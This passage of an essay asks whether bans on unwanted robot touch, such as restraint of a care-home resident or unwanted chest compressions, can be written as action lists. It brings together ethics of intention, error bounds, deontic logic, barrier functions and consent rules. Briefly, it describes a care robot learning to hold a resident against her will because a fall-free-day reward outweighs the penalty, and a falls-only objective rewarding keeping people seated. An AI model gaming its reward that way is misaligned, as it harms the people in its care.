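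Both views give the expected verdicts on the care worker. When the worker catches the slipping resident, the grip may bruise her arm, but the bruise is a side effect of preventing a broken hip and a minor harm by comparison. At the front door, the worker stops her from leaving as a means to something else, such as a quiet afternoon. Scanlon would look at the reasons instead. In the first case, the resident is about to be hurt and wants help. In the second, she has decided to go out, and the staff's convenience does not justify an exception to the rule against holding people who want to leave.

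We have to keep the reasons the same and vary only the intention to tell the two views apart. Suppose the worker catches the resident solely because a fall means an hour of paperwork. It would be perverse to conclude that he should have let her fall. In this case, Thomson and Scanlon seem to be right that he did what he should have done, even though his motive reflects badly on him.

### Where purpose still matters

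According to Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon still gives intentions *predictive significance* in his later book *Moral Dimensions*, because what people intend affects what they are likely to do. Suppose another worker catches the resident because a manager has told him to keep her away from the door. He may catch her as well as anyone else, but he is less likely to let go once she is steady. A colleague who knows this has a good reason to take over.

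An intention can also affect what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of an act, which is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to act for a particular reason. This matters particularly when one person allows something because of what they believe about the other's reasons. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon describes someone who tells his troubles to a friend, not knowing that the friend finds them ludicrous and plans to put them in a comic novel. The friend shouldn't let him go on, because he wouldn't be talking if he knew.

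Scanlon applies the same idea to hospitals. Patients let staff handle their bodies on the understanding that the staff will use approved techniques to improve the patients' health. The impostor violates this understanding, whatever his motive. He can't make proper medical use of what he feels, so he can't provide the benefit for which the patient allowed the contact.

A harder case is a qualified doctor who performs a necessary palpation correctly but secretly does it for sexual pleasure. If the patient agreed to be touched only by someone whose aim was medical, the doctor has taken advantage of a false belief. But Scanlon suggests that the understanding between patient and staff may not refer to intentions, and may require only that staff provide the treatment that medical standards call for. If so, the examination is permissible, though the doctor is a bad person. Many patients would probably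 say that they had agreed to more than a correctly performed examination, which supports the first reading. Even then, the doctor wrongs the patient by exploiting their trust, and the doctor's intention matters because the patient trusted that it was medical.

Lillehammer thinks Scanlon's account leaves something out, because an intention is sometimes part of what makes an act the kind of act it is. His example is someone who tells a group of friends about one friend's embarrassing failure in a talent competition, purely to humiliate him. A care worker might pat a competent adult on the head in front of visitors for the same reason. Scanlon could say that such an act takes advantage of a vulnerable person, or that it reveals a bully who will do worse later. Lillehammer replies that "it was deliberate humiliation" already explains what was wrong with it.

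Scanlon argues in part that people can choose what to do but can't simply choose what to regard as a reason, so a rule requiring them to act for a certain reason would require something they can't choose. Lillehammer objects that people sometimes do choose between aims that seem equally reasonable. Alec Walen objects to Thomson that even if it is right to encourage someone to do an act whatever their intention, it doesn't follow that they may do it with any intention. A manager may be right to tell a spiteful worker to catch the resident, but the worker might still wrong the resident by catching her out of spite. *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (FitzPatrick, 2003) defends double effect by distinguishing types of act from particular instances, so that permissibility no longer depends on the character of one agent.

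People writing rules about touch can avoid much of this disagreement. Applying a ban on "holding a resident as punishment" requires judging why the resident was held. A ban on holding a resident who wants to leave and has the capacity to decide would prevent many of the same holds, and it depends on facts about the resident. Purpose is still hard to avoid when the person agreed to contact only for a particular purpose, or when the purpose is what makes the contact harmful, as with the pat on the head.

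### The problem of closeness

Anyone who bans intended harms must say what counts as intended, which is difficult because people can describe their intentions very narrowly. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, a terror bomber claims that he doesn't intend to kill civilians, because he only needs them to seem dead until the war ends. The care worker at the front door could likewise say that he intended only to keep the resident's forearm where it was, and that her not leaving was a side effect. If such descriptions are acceptable, a ban on intentional restraint never applies to anyone. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, because the harm seems too close to the intended effect to count as a side effect.

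Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something to further a purpose, and harms them through that involvement. The worker can't avoid this test by describing his act as only holding the resident's forearms, because he holds her so that she stays. But the test also covers risky surgery, in which the surgeon deliberately involves the patient and may cause her death. Quinn doesn't forbid all such acts but requires a stronger justification for them than for harm caused indirectly, so the test alone doesn't settle which holds are permissible.

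Chappell (2013) argues in *What have I done?* that our shared understanding of what counts as doing an act should decide. By that standard, anyone watching would say that the worker was stopping the resident from leaving. This is sensible, but it depends on people's judgement, which may not be neutral. In experiments, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. An engineer who asked people to label holds as "intentional restraint" might therefore get labels that reflect their moral verdicts on the holds.

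The American hospital rule on restraint partly avoids the problem because it depends on how a hold affects the patient's movement, and describing a narrower aim doesn't change that effect.

### Whose purpose counts when a robot acts?

Closeness is especially troublesome with a robot, because its software may contain nothing but narrow descriptions. Suppose a care home has a robot that steadies residents as they walk. Engineers trained its policy to reduce falls. One night, a nurse who is short of help tells it to keep a resident in her chair. The resident, who has the capacity to decide, tries to stand up, and the robot holds her forearm against the armrest. "Its purpose" could mean any of four things:

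| Reading of "purpose" | In this case | How the hold looks |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective: the score that training raised | Fewer falls | Protective |
| Planner's current goal: the state that the software is trying to reach | Forearm within 2 cm of a set point | Neither help nor restraint |
| User's instruction | Keep the resident in her chair | Restraint |
| Manufacturer's declared use | Steadying adults who want to walk | Outside the declared use |

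The hold is impermissible on all of these readings because the resident wants to get up, is entitled to decide to, and has not agreed to be held. As Scanlon would expect, we don't have to choose between the readings to reach that verdict. They do matter for other questions, and which one matters depends on the question.

The training objective explains why the policy behaves as it does, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular hold is benign. A robot scored only on falls would score very well if it kept people from ever standing up. The policy may also have learned a narrower goal than the engineers wanted, such as resisting any sudden movement. Engineers can't excuse the objective by saying that nobody chooses their ultimate reasons, because choosing the objective was an ordinary decision. They can ask beforehand whether it is permissible to use that objective to train a robot that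 touches people.

The planner's goal is often the best predictor of what the robot will do in the next few seconds. If the goal is to hold the forearm at a set point until further notice, the robot will probably keep holding on when the resident pulls. But we can tell almost nothing from the goal about what kind of act the hold is, and a ban based only on such goals would fail in the same way as a ban on the worker's narrowly described intentions.

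The user's instruction matters most when we judge the people involved. The nurse wanted someone restrained, and she can be criticized for that even if the robot ignores her. But a user may also give an instruction as a pretext for some other purpose.

The declared use is usually closest to what the resident was told, and so to what she agreed to. If she accepted help with walking, her consent doesn't cover being kept in a chair, whatever instruction the nurse typed. When the declaration and her agreement differ, her agreement limits what the robot may do to her. A manufacturer may declare that the robot can support people by the waist, but a resident who has agreed only to a hand on her arm has not waived her claim against being held by the waist. If she asks for a kind of support that the manufacturer advises against, she waives her claim against it, but the support is no safer.

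## Can a prohibition be written purely as a constraint on actions?

The resident's agreement limits what the robot in her care home may do to her, but the robot's motor commands don't record that agreement. If an engineer tries to ban unlawful restraint by listing forbidden commands, making the list longer or more detailed therefore won't solve this problem. A single motion that is permissible in one situation and prohibited in another is enough to show this.

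### One list for two contexts

Let *x* be a context and F(*x*) the set of actions forbidden in it. A pure action constraint forbids the same set of actions, C, in every context. It can fail by *over-blocking*, which is forbidding a permissible contact, or by *under-blocking*, which is allowing an impermissible one.

Take a single action *a*, such as a stored series of torques that pushes on a breastbone 110 times a minute. In context *x*₁, the person is awake and telling the robot to stop, so *a* is in F(*x*₁). In context *x*₂, the person is in cardiac arrest and has never refused resuscitation, so *a* is not in F(*x*₂). The engineer has to decide whether to put *a* in C:

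- If *a* is in C, the robot may not resuscitate the person in *x*₂, so the rule over-blocks.
- If *a* is not in C, the rule lets the robot pound on the chest of the person in *x*₁, so it under-blocks.

There is no other option, because an action either belongs to a set or doesn't. More computing power or training data would not help.

The engineer can still choose which error to make. A list of only the actions forbidden in every context can let some forbidden actions through but never blocks a permitted one, while a list of every action forbidden in at least one context can block permitted actions but never lets a forbidden one through. A single list avoids both errors only if the same actions are forbidden in every context the robot meets.

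In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) built a computer maze with rooms of five colours. The program moving through it has 15 actions, five copies each of "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward", and only three of the 15 work in a room of any given colour. The first list, of actions forbidden everywhere, would be empty. The second, of actions forbidden somewhere, would contain all 15, so the program could never move.

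Seurin and his co-authors therefore define a forbidden action as a function of both the state and the action. They trained a network to predict, from the program's view of the room, which actions the maze would reject. A standard learning program without this addition reached the exit only about 20% of the time. It usually learned the right actions for one colour and kept trying them in rooms of other colours. The maze is an easy case because the colour of the room determines which actions are valid, whereas no such marker shows whether a person has consented.

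People may never make exactly the same motion twice, but a robot can replay a stored sequence as often as anyone likes, so the same *a* can occur in both contexts. Sensor feedback may make each repetition slightly different, because one chest is stiffer than another, but these differences help the rule-writer only if they correlate with whether the contact is permissible or prohibited.

### The lowest possible error rate

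Suppose that a share *p* of all contacts with a particular path, speed and force is prohibited. A rule based only on these motion features has to treat all those contacts alike. If it allows them, it is wrong about a share *p*, and if it blocks them, it is wrong about 1 − *p*. Its error rate on these contacts is therefore at least min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the smaller of the two shares.

Blocking at random doesn't help. If the rule blocks each contact with probability *q*, its expected error rate is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. This is linear in *q*, so it is lowest at one end, where the rule either blocks everything or allows everything.

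For a robot that makes many different motions, we average this minimum over all of them. The result is called the Bayes error, and *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives it as

R* = E[min(P(0|X), P(1|X))].

Here X stands for the features the rule uses, 0 means permissible, 1 means prohibited, and E is the average over all contacts. No rule that uses only X can have a lower error rate than R*.

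When half of all contacts are prohibited, R* is half the overlap between the motions of the two groups. If the motions have the same distribution, the overlap is complete and no rule does better than a coin toss. If the overlap is 20%, the best rule misclassifies 10% of contacts. The overlap is complete for a robot that replays one recording for every purpose, but the experiments on reaching and grasping suggest that it may be incomplete for human hands.

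Using more features never raises R* and may lower it. Contextual information could reduce R* to zero if it settled every case. But the same bound applies to a rule that uses context but lacks an important fact, such as a refusal of resuscitation that is still in a drawer at the patient's home.

### A thousand resuscitations with invented figures

Suppose robots in a group of hospitals propose 1,000 sequences of chest compressions, all with the same motion. Of these, 950 are permissible. The other 50 are prohibited because the patient's heart is beating or the patient has refused resuscitation. A context check would catch 90% of the prohibited sequences and wrongly stop 4% of the permissible ones. These figures are invented.

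| Rule | Prohibited sequences allowed | Permissible sequences stopped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Block everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Block nine in ten at random | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Check the context | 5 | 38 | 43 |

Since *p* is 5%, any rule based only on the motion makes at least 50 errors on average, while the context check makes 43. The context check has a much larger advantage over random blocking, which also lets through only 5 prohibited sequences but denies compressions to 855 people who should get them, compared with 38 for the context check.

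Still, 43 errors is not far below 50, and the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Let W be the cost of allowing a prohibited contact and D the cost of denying a permissible one. Allowing a contact has an expected cost of *p*W, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)D. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

*p* ≥ D / (D + W).

This is a simple case of the threshold that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision with two options. If W and D are equal, the robot should block a contact when it is more likely than not to be prohibited. If W is 19 times D, the threshold falls to 5%, and blocking all 1,000 sequences is as good as allowing them all. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

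The total harm from using the context check is 5W + 38D. This is less than the harm from allowing everything if W is more than about 0.84 times D, and less than the harm from blocking everything if W is less than about 182 times D. For a massage robot with the same error rates, W would probably fall between these limits. Wrongly massaging a visitor is worse than wrongly turning away a client, who only loses a massage, because a court might call the unwanted massage battery if a person did it.

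Resuscitation may well fall outside the range, because a patient who needs compressions and doesn't get them will probably die. Suppose denying them is ten times as bad as giving them wrongly. Allowing everything then does as much harm as 5 denials, and using the context check does as much as 38.5. The check would be worth using only if it wrongly stopped fewer than 4.5 of the 950 permissible sequences, or about one in 200. So a rule that depends on context can be worse than one that ignores it, if the robot misreads the context too often and those errors do serious harm.

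Resuscitation experts have faced a real version of this choice. Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, reviewed five studies of people who received compressions from bystanders but whom ambulance staff judged not to be in cardiac arrest. Of 1,031 such people, nine had injuries, including broken ribs and internal bleeding, and another 24 had symptoms such as chest pain. None of the studies attributed a death to the compressions. In 2020, the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation advised bystanders to start compressions if they presume a cardiac arrest, because the possible benefit outweighs the low risk of harm. In the terms used here, the committee judged D to be much larger than W.

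The evidence is weak, as Williamson and colleagues acknowledge. Most of these people received compressions for less than five minutes, and some may have been in cardiac arrest when the bystander began. Medical records can also miss a broken rib that starts to hurt later.

More importantly for a rule about assault, the studies counted physical injuries from attempts to help. They don't measure how bad it is to give compressions to someone who is awake and begging the robot to stop, or who refused them in writing. W therefore also depends on context. Elkan notes that costs can differ from case to case. For example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. A pure action constraint has to use one threshold for all these people, even though they differ in how likely a wrong is and how bad it would be.

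### Commands and contact forces

An engineer can test the factory limits on force without asking whether anyone has consented, but these limits aren't purely constraints on actions, because a robot's commands alone don't determine the force on a body. Under *compliant control*, where the hand acts like the spring described earlier, the force is F = KBd/(K + B), so it depends on the body's stiffness *B* as well as the controller's stiffness *K* and the target depth *d*.

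Suppose K is 10 N/mm and the target is 22 mm below the skin. The hand presses with 110 N on the spring DGUV uses to imitate an abdomen, which also has a stiffness of 10 N/mm. This force is exactly the clamping limit for the abdomen. The same command produces about 157 N, exceeding the chest limit of 140 N, on the stiffer spring that imitates a chest.

An engineer could keep the force below a limit by restricting only the robot's commands and assuming the stiffest possible body. Against something rigid, the force is K*d, so a limit of 110 N would allow a target no more than 11 mm below the surface. The robot would then press on the imitation abdomen with only 55 N, half the limit. The rule would be safe, but on any body that gives way it would also block commands that would keep the force within the limit.

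Even this cautious rule requires the robot to locate the skin. The command specifies a point in the room, and that point's depth below the skin changes when the patient breathes in or rolls over. Commanding torques instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the resulting force depends on where along the arm the contact is. A torque of 4 newton-metres at the elbow produces a force of 10 N at 40 cm from the joint, but 20 N at 20 cm.

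For these reasons, engineers usually have the robot measure the force, or estimate it from the torques in its joints, and ease off when the reading gets too high. The reading then determines which commands are forbidden, so by the definition used here, even a force limit is a context-reading constraint, although it uses very little of the context. Seurin and colleagues give two more examples, a monitor that protects a robot's motors from overheating and a cleaning robot that turns round at an obstacle. A fixed range of angles for each joint is much closer to a pure action constraint.

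Engineers already accept safety rules that depend on the state of the world, so the disagreement is about which facts a rule should depend on. Force and temperature are easy cases because a cheap sensor can measure them.

If an action should be allowed in one context and prohibited in another, and a robot will meet both, no fixed list of prohibited actions can be right in both. This argument against pure action constraints doesn't show that fixed lists are useless, or that any available rule that depends on context would make fewer serious mistakes. It also doesn't establish how often the two contexts occur. A defender of fixed lists can therefore deny that the robot will meet both contexts, accept being wrong in one of them, or define actions differently.

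### Motions that are never right

Some motions may be wrong in every situation a particular robot will meet. A robot that helps people out of bed never needs to swing its arm at head height as fast as its motors allow. Its makers can forbid this outright, and the ban will never prevent a legitimate contact. They can often enforce it inside the motor controllers, where it will keep working even if the robot's cameras fail or its learned policy outputs a bizarre command.

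This is a good reason to have such bans, but they cover fewer cases than one might expect. "Never press on a throat" would stop a robot from putting needed pressure on a bleeding neck wound. The robot must also find the throat before it can avoid it, so the rule isn't about commands alone. With rules about commands alone, the makers can mostly cap speeds, torques and joint angles. Such caps prevent some of the most violent contacts, but any setting that allows the permissible member of a matched pair also allows the other one.

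The narrower a robot's job, the more motions are never right for it. A robot that folds laundry has no reason to press on anyone's chest, so its makers could forbid every command that would move its arm past the edge of the folding table. That would rule out both resuscitation and assault by keeping the arm away from people.

### When over-blocking is acceptable

Makers could also accept that a robot will refuse some permissible contacts. For many robots this is plainly right. For example, a delivery robot that never touches anyone on purpose will never comfort a crying child by touch, but few people would want a delivery robot to do that.

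How much harm a refusal does depends on who else could help. A robot's refusal to give chest compressions does little harm if a paramedic is beside it, but may be fatal if the robot is alone in a flat with someone whose heart has stopped. The American Heart Association's *Part 7*, its guideline on basic life support for adults, lists early, high-quality resuscitation and prompt defibrillation as the most important interventions in cardiac arrest. It also cites a 2015 report in which only 18% of Americans surveyed had current training in resuscitation, so a designer can't assume that a competent person will be nearby.

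A harder problem is that blocking an action can itself do harm. In the maze, a program whose action is rejected stays where it is and can try something else. A robot holding a slipping resident by the forearm has no neutral option. She falls if the rule forbids the robot to hold her, and if the rule forbids it to let go, it will keep holding her after she has regained her balance and wants to leave. Blocking too much is acceptable when the robot has not yet touched anyone, because the person is left as they were. Once the robot is supporting someone's weight, its makers have to compare the harm of holding on with the harm of letting go, and the comparison changes as the person moves.

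### Fixing the context in advance

A fixed list of forbidden actions can also be exactly right if the robot works only in places and at times where the same actions are always forbidden.

Suppose a massage robot works in a locked room and can perform only one routine, on the shoulders and upper back. A receptionist confirms each client's booking, asks about injuries, explains what the robot will do and opens the door. A list that allows this routine and forbids everything else could be very accurate in that room, even though the robot has no information about bookings or consent. The receptionist checks the context instead, and is probably much better at it than the robot would be. A mechanical compression device is similar, because the rescuer confirms that the patient needs compressions before pressing the start button.

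I expect this to be the best arrangement for many early robots, and I see little reason to consider it a cheat.

 

One weakness of the arrangement is that the receptionist checks the context only once, and it can change while the robot is working. The client may change her mind halfway through, or a patient's heart may start beating again, so that compressions are no longer needed. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute (another invented figure) of a change that makes the contact impermissible. The chance that the contact is still permissible is then 98% after two minutes, but only 55% after an hour. Checking in advance therefore suits short contacts better than long ones. A stop button helps with long ones, but a robot that obeys it is no longer following a fixed list of actions, because what it may do depends on whether someone has pressed the button.

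The other weakness appears when the owner moves the robot to a new site. In the studies that Williamson and colleagues reviewed, about one in five people who received compressions from a bystander were not in cardiac arrest according to ambulance staff, but the share ranged from 3% to 40%. Part of that range comes from differences in how the studies defined cardiac arrest and chose their patients, but suppose a robot's makers decide to block compressions when the probability that the person is not in cardiac arrest exceeds 10%. If the motion reveals nothing about the patient, they should allow compressions where the share is 3% and forbid them where it is 40%, even though the robot makes the same motions in both places. Elkan gives a formula for updating the probabilities when the share changes, but it assumes that nothing else has changed about people who are in cardiac arrest or people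 who are not. The makers would have to check that assumption at each new site.

### Actions with labels

The last option is to change what counts as an action. The list could contain named actions such as "resuscitate", "examine" and "restrain as punishment" instead of torques. The robot's planning software would select a name, and a lower layer would turn it into movements. A rule could then forbid "assault" and allow "resuscitate", even if the two lead to identical torques.

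A system that learns by trial and error learns to collect as much reward as it can. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that such a system could also learn *side-constraints*, which block certain actions, either single movements or longer routines. They argued that blocking can work better than a penalty, because a system may accept a penalty now for a larger reward later. For example, if a care robot loses 10 points for holding a resident against her will and gains 12 for a day without falls, it may learn to hold her. The main drawback, they said, is that people have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

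*Deontic logic* is the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation, and Krister Segerberg devised a version of it that applies to actions. Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2025) explain this version in *Deontic Action Logics*. Each action name stands for a set of *realisations*, the particular ways of carrying out the action. Some realisations are permitted, some are forbidden, and none is both. A named action is forbidden only if all its realisations are forbidden, and permitted only if all are permitted.

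On this definition, "pushing on a chest" is neither forbidden nor permitted, because some of its realisations are resuscitations and others are assaults. "Assaulting" is forbidden, because all of its realisations are forbidden. The rule "never assault" is therefore correct without exception, but a robot can't follow it until something determines which of its possible movements would be assaults.

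The logic also allows names to be combined. Areces and colleagues use the example of driving while drinking, which can be forbidden even if driving alone is not. A rule-writer could similarly forbid "pushing on a chest while the person refuses". The second half of that name describes the person, not the robot's movement, so the action again includes context. Areces and colleagues include context more explicitly by adding statements about the world to the logic. They can then write that nobody without a licence is permitted to drive, which keeps the fact about the licence separate from the permission.

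Their licence example also shows what can go wrong when a list of prohibitions is incomplete. Suppose that driving is forbidden for John if he has no licence, and that driving is not forbidden for John. In ordinary logic, it follows that he has a licence. A robot that reasoned this way could start from the rule that compressions are forbidden if the heart has not stopped, notice that its list doesn't forbid compressions, and conclude from that omission alone that the patient's heart has stopped.

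Areces and colleagues avoid the inference by using intuitionistic logic, in which a statement counts as true only if there is a proof or other evidence for it. They suggest this could suit robots with unclear sensor readings. For example, a cleaning robot that can't tell whether there is a doorway ahead need not accept either that there is one or that there isn't. Intuitionistic logic prevents a bad conclusion about the patient's heart, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should start compressions while the evidence is missing.

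The original argument also applies to labelled movements if we treat each pair of a movement and a label as a single action. If the software can attach "resuscitate" to compressions whatever the patient's condition, the same labelled action can occur both in cardiac arrest and in an assault, and a fixed list again has to be wrong about one of them. If the software attaches the label only when the patient really needs resuscitation and hasn't refused it, the list can be right every time. But then the software is checking the context, and the prohibition is only as reliable as that check.

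Labels are still useful because they show where the check has to happen. A hospital can require a clinician to authorise "resuscitate" or "examine" and keep a record of who did so. One decision then covers the thousands of separate torques in a procedure. The impostor in the white coat could get around this by choosing "examine" himself, so the hospital would also have to control who may choose the label.

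The same dependence on labels appears in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), which describes a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps them in and out of the shower and makes breakfast. The robot earns rewards for these tasks but must respect private spaces and local ideas of decency. Makarova and Abbas express such norms as formulas that can include probabilities. Their algorithm then searches for a high-reward policy among those that satisfy the formula, though it may not find the best one.

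A norm for this robot might be that it must have at least a 99% probability of never entering an occupied bathroom uninvited. The algorithm can check a policy against this norm because the model's designer has labeled every state with the facts that hold there, such as "occupied" or "invited". If the robot's software applies "invited" when the resident has called out "in a minute", the robot can satisfy the formula and still walk in on her. Makarova and Abbas point out that engineers often base such probability thresholds on how frequently a system's components fail, and this robot's components would include whatever decides that the resident has said yes.

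## What can a rule do when it also reads the situation?

A rule that stops a home-care robot from walking in on someone in the bathroom must take into account whether anyone is in there and what they have said. Such a rule can use current sensor readings, history, or an estimate of hidden facts. Rules that go further beyond the sensor readings can separate more of the four pairs of cases, but they are harder to verify.

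### Rules about the physical state

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. If engineers can write down that set, they can use well-tested mathematics to enforce this kind of safety.

One method is constrained reinforcement learning. The engineer scores each bad event by severity, and the policy learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of those scores under a limit. This is a sensible way to reduce wear on a gearbox, but the limit applies to an average. If it allows one wrongful hold per thousand shifts, a policy can hold a resident against her will that often and still comply.

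A *control barrier function* applies at every moment. The engineer writes a function h of the state x that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. The controller accepts a command u only if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f(x) is how the state changes if the robot does nothing, and g(x)u is the change the command adds. The gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction h rises fastest, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h, is zero when h is zero, and sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. If the policy outputs a command that breaks the condition, the controller substitutes the closest one that meets it. A robot that starts in the safe set then stays there, provided the model of its movement is right.

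Suppose the force limit on the abdomen is 110 N, the current force is F, the margin h is 110 − F, and α(h) is 0.25h per second. At 70 N, the margin is 40 N, so the force may rise by at most 10 N per second. At 106 N it may rise by at most 1 N per second, and at 110 N it may not rise at all.

The limit can also depend on the person's condition. An engineer could allow 600 N on the breastbone when a monitor shows cardiac arrest and 140 N otherwise, with a much steeper α so that compressions are fast enough. This rule separates resuscitation from an assault with the same motion, except when the patient has refused resuscitation. It still depends on the monitor, which may miss cardiac arrests in which the heart produces an orderly electrical signal but pumps no blood.

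The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the facts during contact. If the heart starts beating again while the robot is pressing with 500 N, the limit drops to 140 N and h jumps from 100 to −360, which puts the robot outside the safe set even though its hand hasn't moved. The condition then makes the robot reduce the force at a speed that depends on α. A quick release is fine when the robot is pressing on a chest, but it could drop a resident who is leaning on the robot's hand.

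### Rules about what has happened

A massage client says "not my neck". A minute later, she may be silent again, with her muscles and posture just as they were before she spoke. A rule that uses only her present physical state would then treat her neck as it did before, so the robot has to remember what she said.

*Temporal logic* adds expressions such as "always" and "since" to ordinary logic. A rule about permission could be

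G( touch_b → ( ¬no_b S yes_b ) ).

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and S means "since". The statement touch_b is true when the robot is touching body part b, yes_b when the person permits this, and no_b when they refuse or withdraw permission. The formula therefore allows the robot to touch a body part only if the person has said yes to it and has not said no since.

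Engineers can enforce a consent rule with a simple filter. The robot stores one bit for each body part, which it turns on when the person consents and off when the person refuses. The filter blocks any command that would make the robot touch a part whose bit is off. To respect the scope of consent, the robot also needs separate bits for different purposes and agents, and a timer to clear them. Storing consent is much easier than deciding what counts as consent.

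This rule separates the booked massage from the unbooked one. It also needs an exception for emergencies and a deadline for letting go, because the robot's hand is already on the resident's arm when she asks to leave. An engineer might require the robot to let go within one second unless she would fall.

History is part of the robot's state once it is stored in memory, but somebody has to decide to store it. In Sinha and colleagues' example, a robot that has loosened a container's lid must remember doing so to know where it can safely grip. No amount of memory would expose the impostor, however, because his patient consented and never withdrew consent.

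### Rules about what is probably true

To deal with the impostor, the robot has to estimate something it can't observe. A belief-based rule blocks an action a if

P(a ∈ F(x) | o₁, …, oₜ) ≥ θ.

As before, x is the true context and F(x) is the set of actions forbidden in it. The robot's observations up to time t are o₁ to oₜ, and P is the probability, given those observations, that the action is forbidden. The threshold θ can be set to D/(D + W), from the earlier comparison of losses, where D is the loss from denying a permissible contact and W is the loss from allowing a prohibited one.

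Suppose that one in a thousand people who tell a robot to examine a patient is an impostor, that 99% of genuine clinicians can enter a valid staff login, and that 5% of impostors have stolen one. The probability that someone is an impostor rises to about 9% if they have no login and falls to about 1 in 20,000 if they have one. When W is 19 times D, the threshold is 5%, so the robot would refuse anyone without a login. These figures are invented, but they show how a login check could pick out impostors much better than the camera that watched examiners' hands.

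The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Sinha and colleagues explain that a common way to measure uncertainty, training several models and checking whether they disagree, takes too much computation with the largest models. It is also hard to say what counts as an unfamiliar situation for a model trained on much of the internet. A robot can ask a person when it is unsure, but asking too often will overwhelm the people who answer.

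| Pair | Physical state | Adding history | Adding belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest compressions | Separates cardiac arrest from a beating heart | Respects a refusal on file | Allows for a faulty monitor |
| Massage | No help | Separates client from visitor | Allows for mistaken identity |
| Palpation | No help | No help, since both patients said yes | Helps if there is evidence about the examiner |
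| Grip on the forearm | Separates falling from standing | Registers that she has asked to go | Helps judge whether she can make the decision |

### Can anyone list the rules in advance?

Somebody has to write down what all these rules forbid. Sinha and colleagues think this is possible for much of physical safety but not for *semantic safety*, which depends on what things and situations mean. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a heater. They say listing every such constraint is infeasible, and that even defining a set of states that captures both geometry and meaning is extremely hard.

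The paper is a position paper and offers no proof or experiment, but its claim is easy to believe because a thousand household objects make almost 500,000 pairs, and whether a pair is dangerous can depend on who is in the room. It also places physical and semantic safety on a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, a judgement depends more on context, and more time passes between the mistake and the harm.

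An unwanted stroke of the cheek doesn't fit this spectrum well. Whether it is wrong depends almost entirely on context, but the wrong is immediate and may have no physical consequences. The difficulty with listing is also different. The rule itself can be short, such as "Don't touch people without their permission, except in an emergency", but nobody can list every word, gesture and silence that might count as permission. Engineers have therefore started to use large AI models to interpret the situation while the robot is working.

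### CORE

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe CORE, which works out safety rules from what a mobile robot's camera sees. Nobody gives it a map or a list of local hazards. It works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, looks at the scene and names safe and unsafe regions. It has four expressions for this: *on*, *near*, *around* and *between*. For example, it might mark the floor as safe and the area around a wet floor sign as unsafe.
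2. Other software finds these things in the image and projects the regions onto a floor map with cells 20 cm wide. Each cell collects "safe" and "unsafe" points, and the robot treats it as safe if at least half its points are safe.
3. A control barrier function, with h as the distance to the edge of the safe area, changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep it inside.

The team tested CORE on 12 simulated tasks in a warehouse, a hospital and outdoors, running each task five times. In half of the tasks, the robot's ordinary controller tried to do something inappropriate, such as drive through a line of traffic cones or cut across the grass. The team also ran six tasks, five times each, on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot.

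| System | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only, simulated | 100% | 0% |
| Rules written before seeing the scene, simulated | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| CORE, simulated | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Correct rules supplied in advance, simulated | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE on Spot | 86.6% | 86.6% |

Like a force limit on massage, obstacle avoidance failed because it allowed everything that was physically harmless. The generic rules did only slightly better, because the language model wrote them without information about what the robot would encounter. CORE performed almost as well as the version with correct rules, which is good evidence that reading the scene helps.

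In one run, the model listed only a bin and a table as obstacles and reported no hazards, although a wet floor sign was plainly visible in the image. In other cases, depth measurement errors created false obstacles that blocked a safe route. On Spot, most failures came from missing an object or putting the unsafe region in the wrong place. These errors were in the rules or the map. The robot reliably obeyed its rules, and the team traced no failure, simulated or real, to the barrier function.

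Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that 90% of journeys would be safe. They assumed that each look at a hazard has at least a 75% chance of detecting it, and that a robot moving at 0.35 metres per second gets three looks while it covers four metres. If the looks are independent, the chance of missing the hazard all three times is at most 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Their guarantee is weaker because it also counts late detections against the robot.

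However, looking again doesn't help if the model cannot recognise a certain kind of hazard. The authors acknowledge that the guarantee could then fall to 75%. Repeated looks may help even less with consent, because a model that mistakes a frightened person's silence for agreement will probably make the same mistake every time.

None of the 12 simulated tasks involved touch, consent or restraint. The closest was keeping away from a person in a hospital. CORE instructs the model to treat the space around people as off limits, and its four expressions cannot represent a rule such as "you may touch this person's arm but not her shoulder". CORE also discards measurements within three metres of the robot, because nearby objects block the camera's view. That makes sense for driving down a corridor, but a robot holding someone's forearm needs to see the person it is holding.

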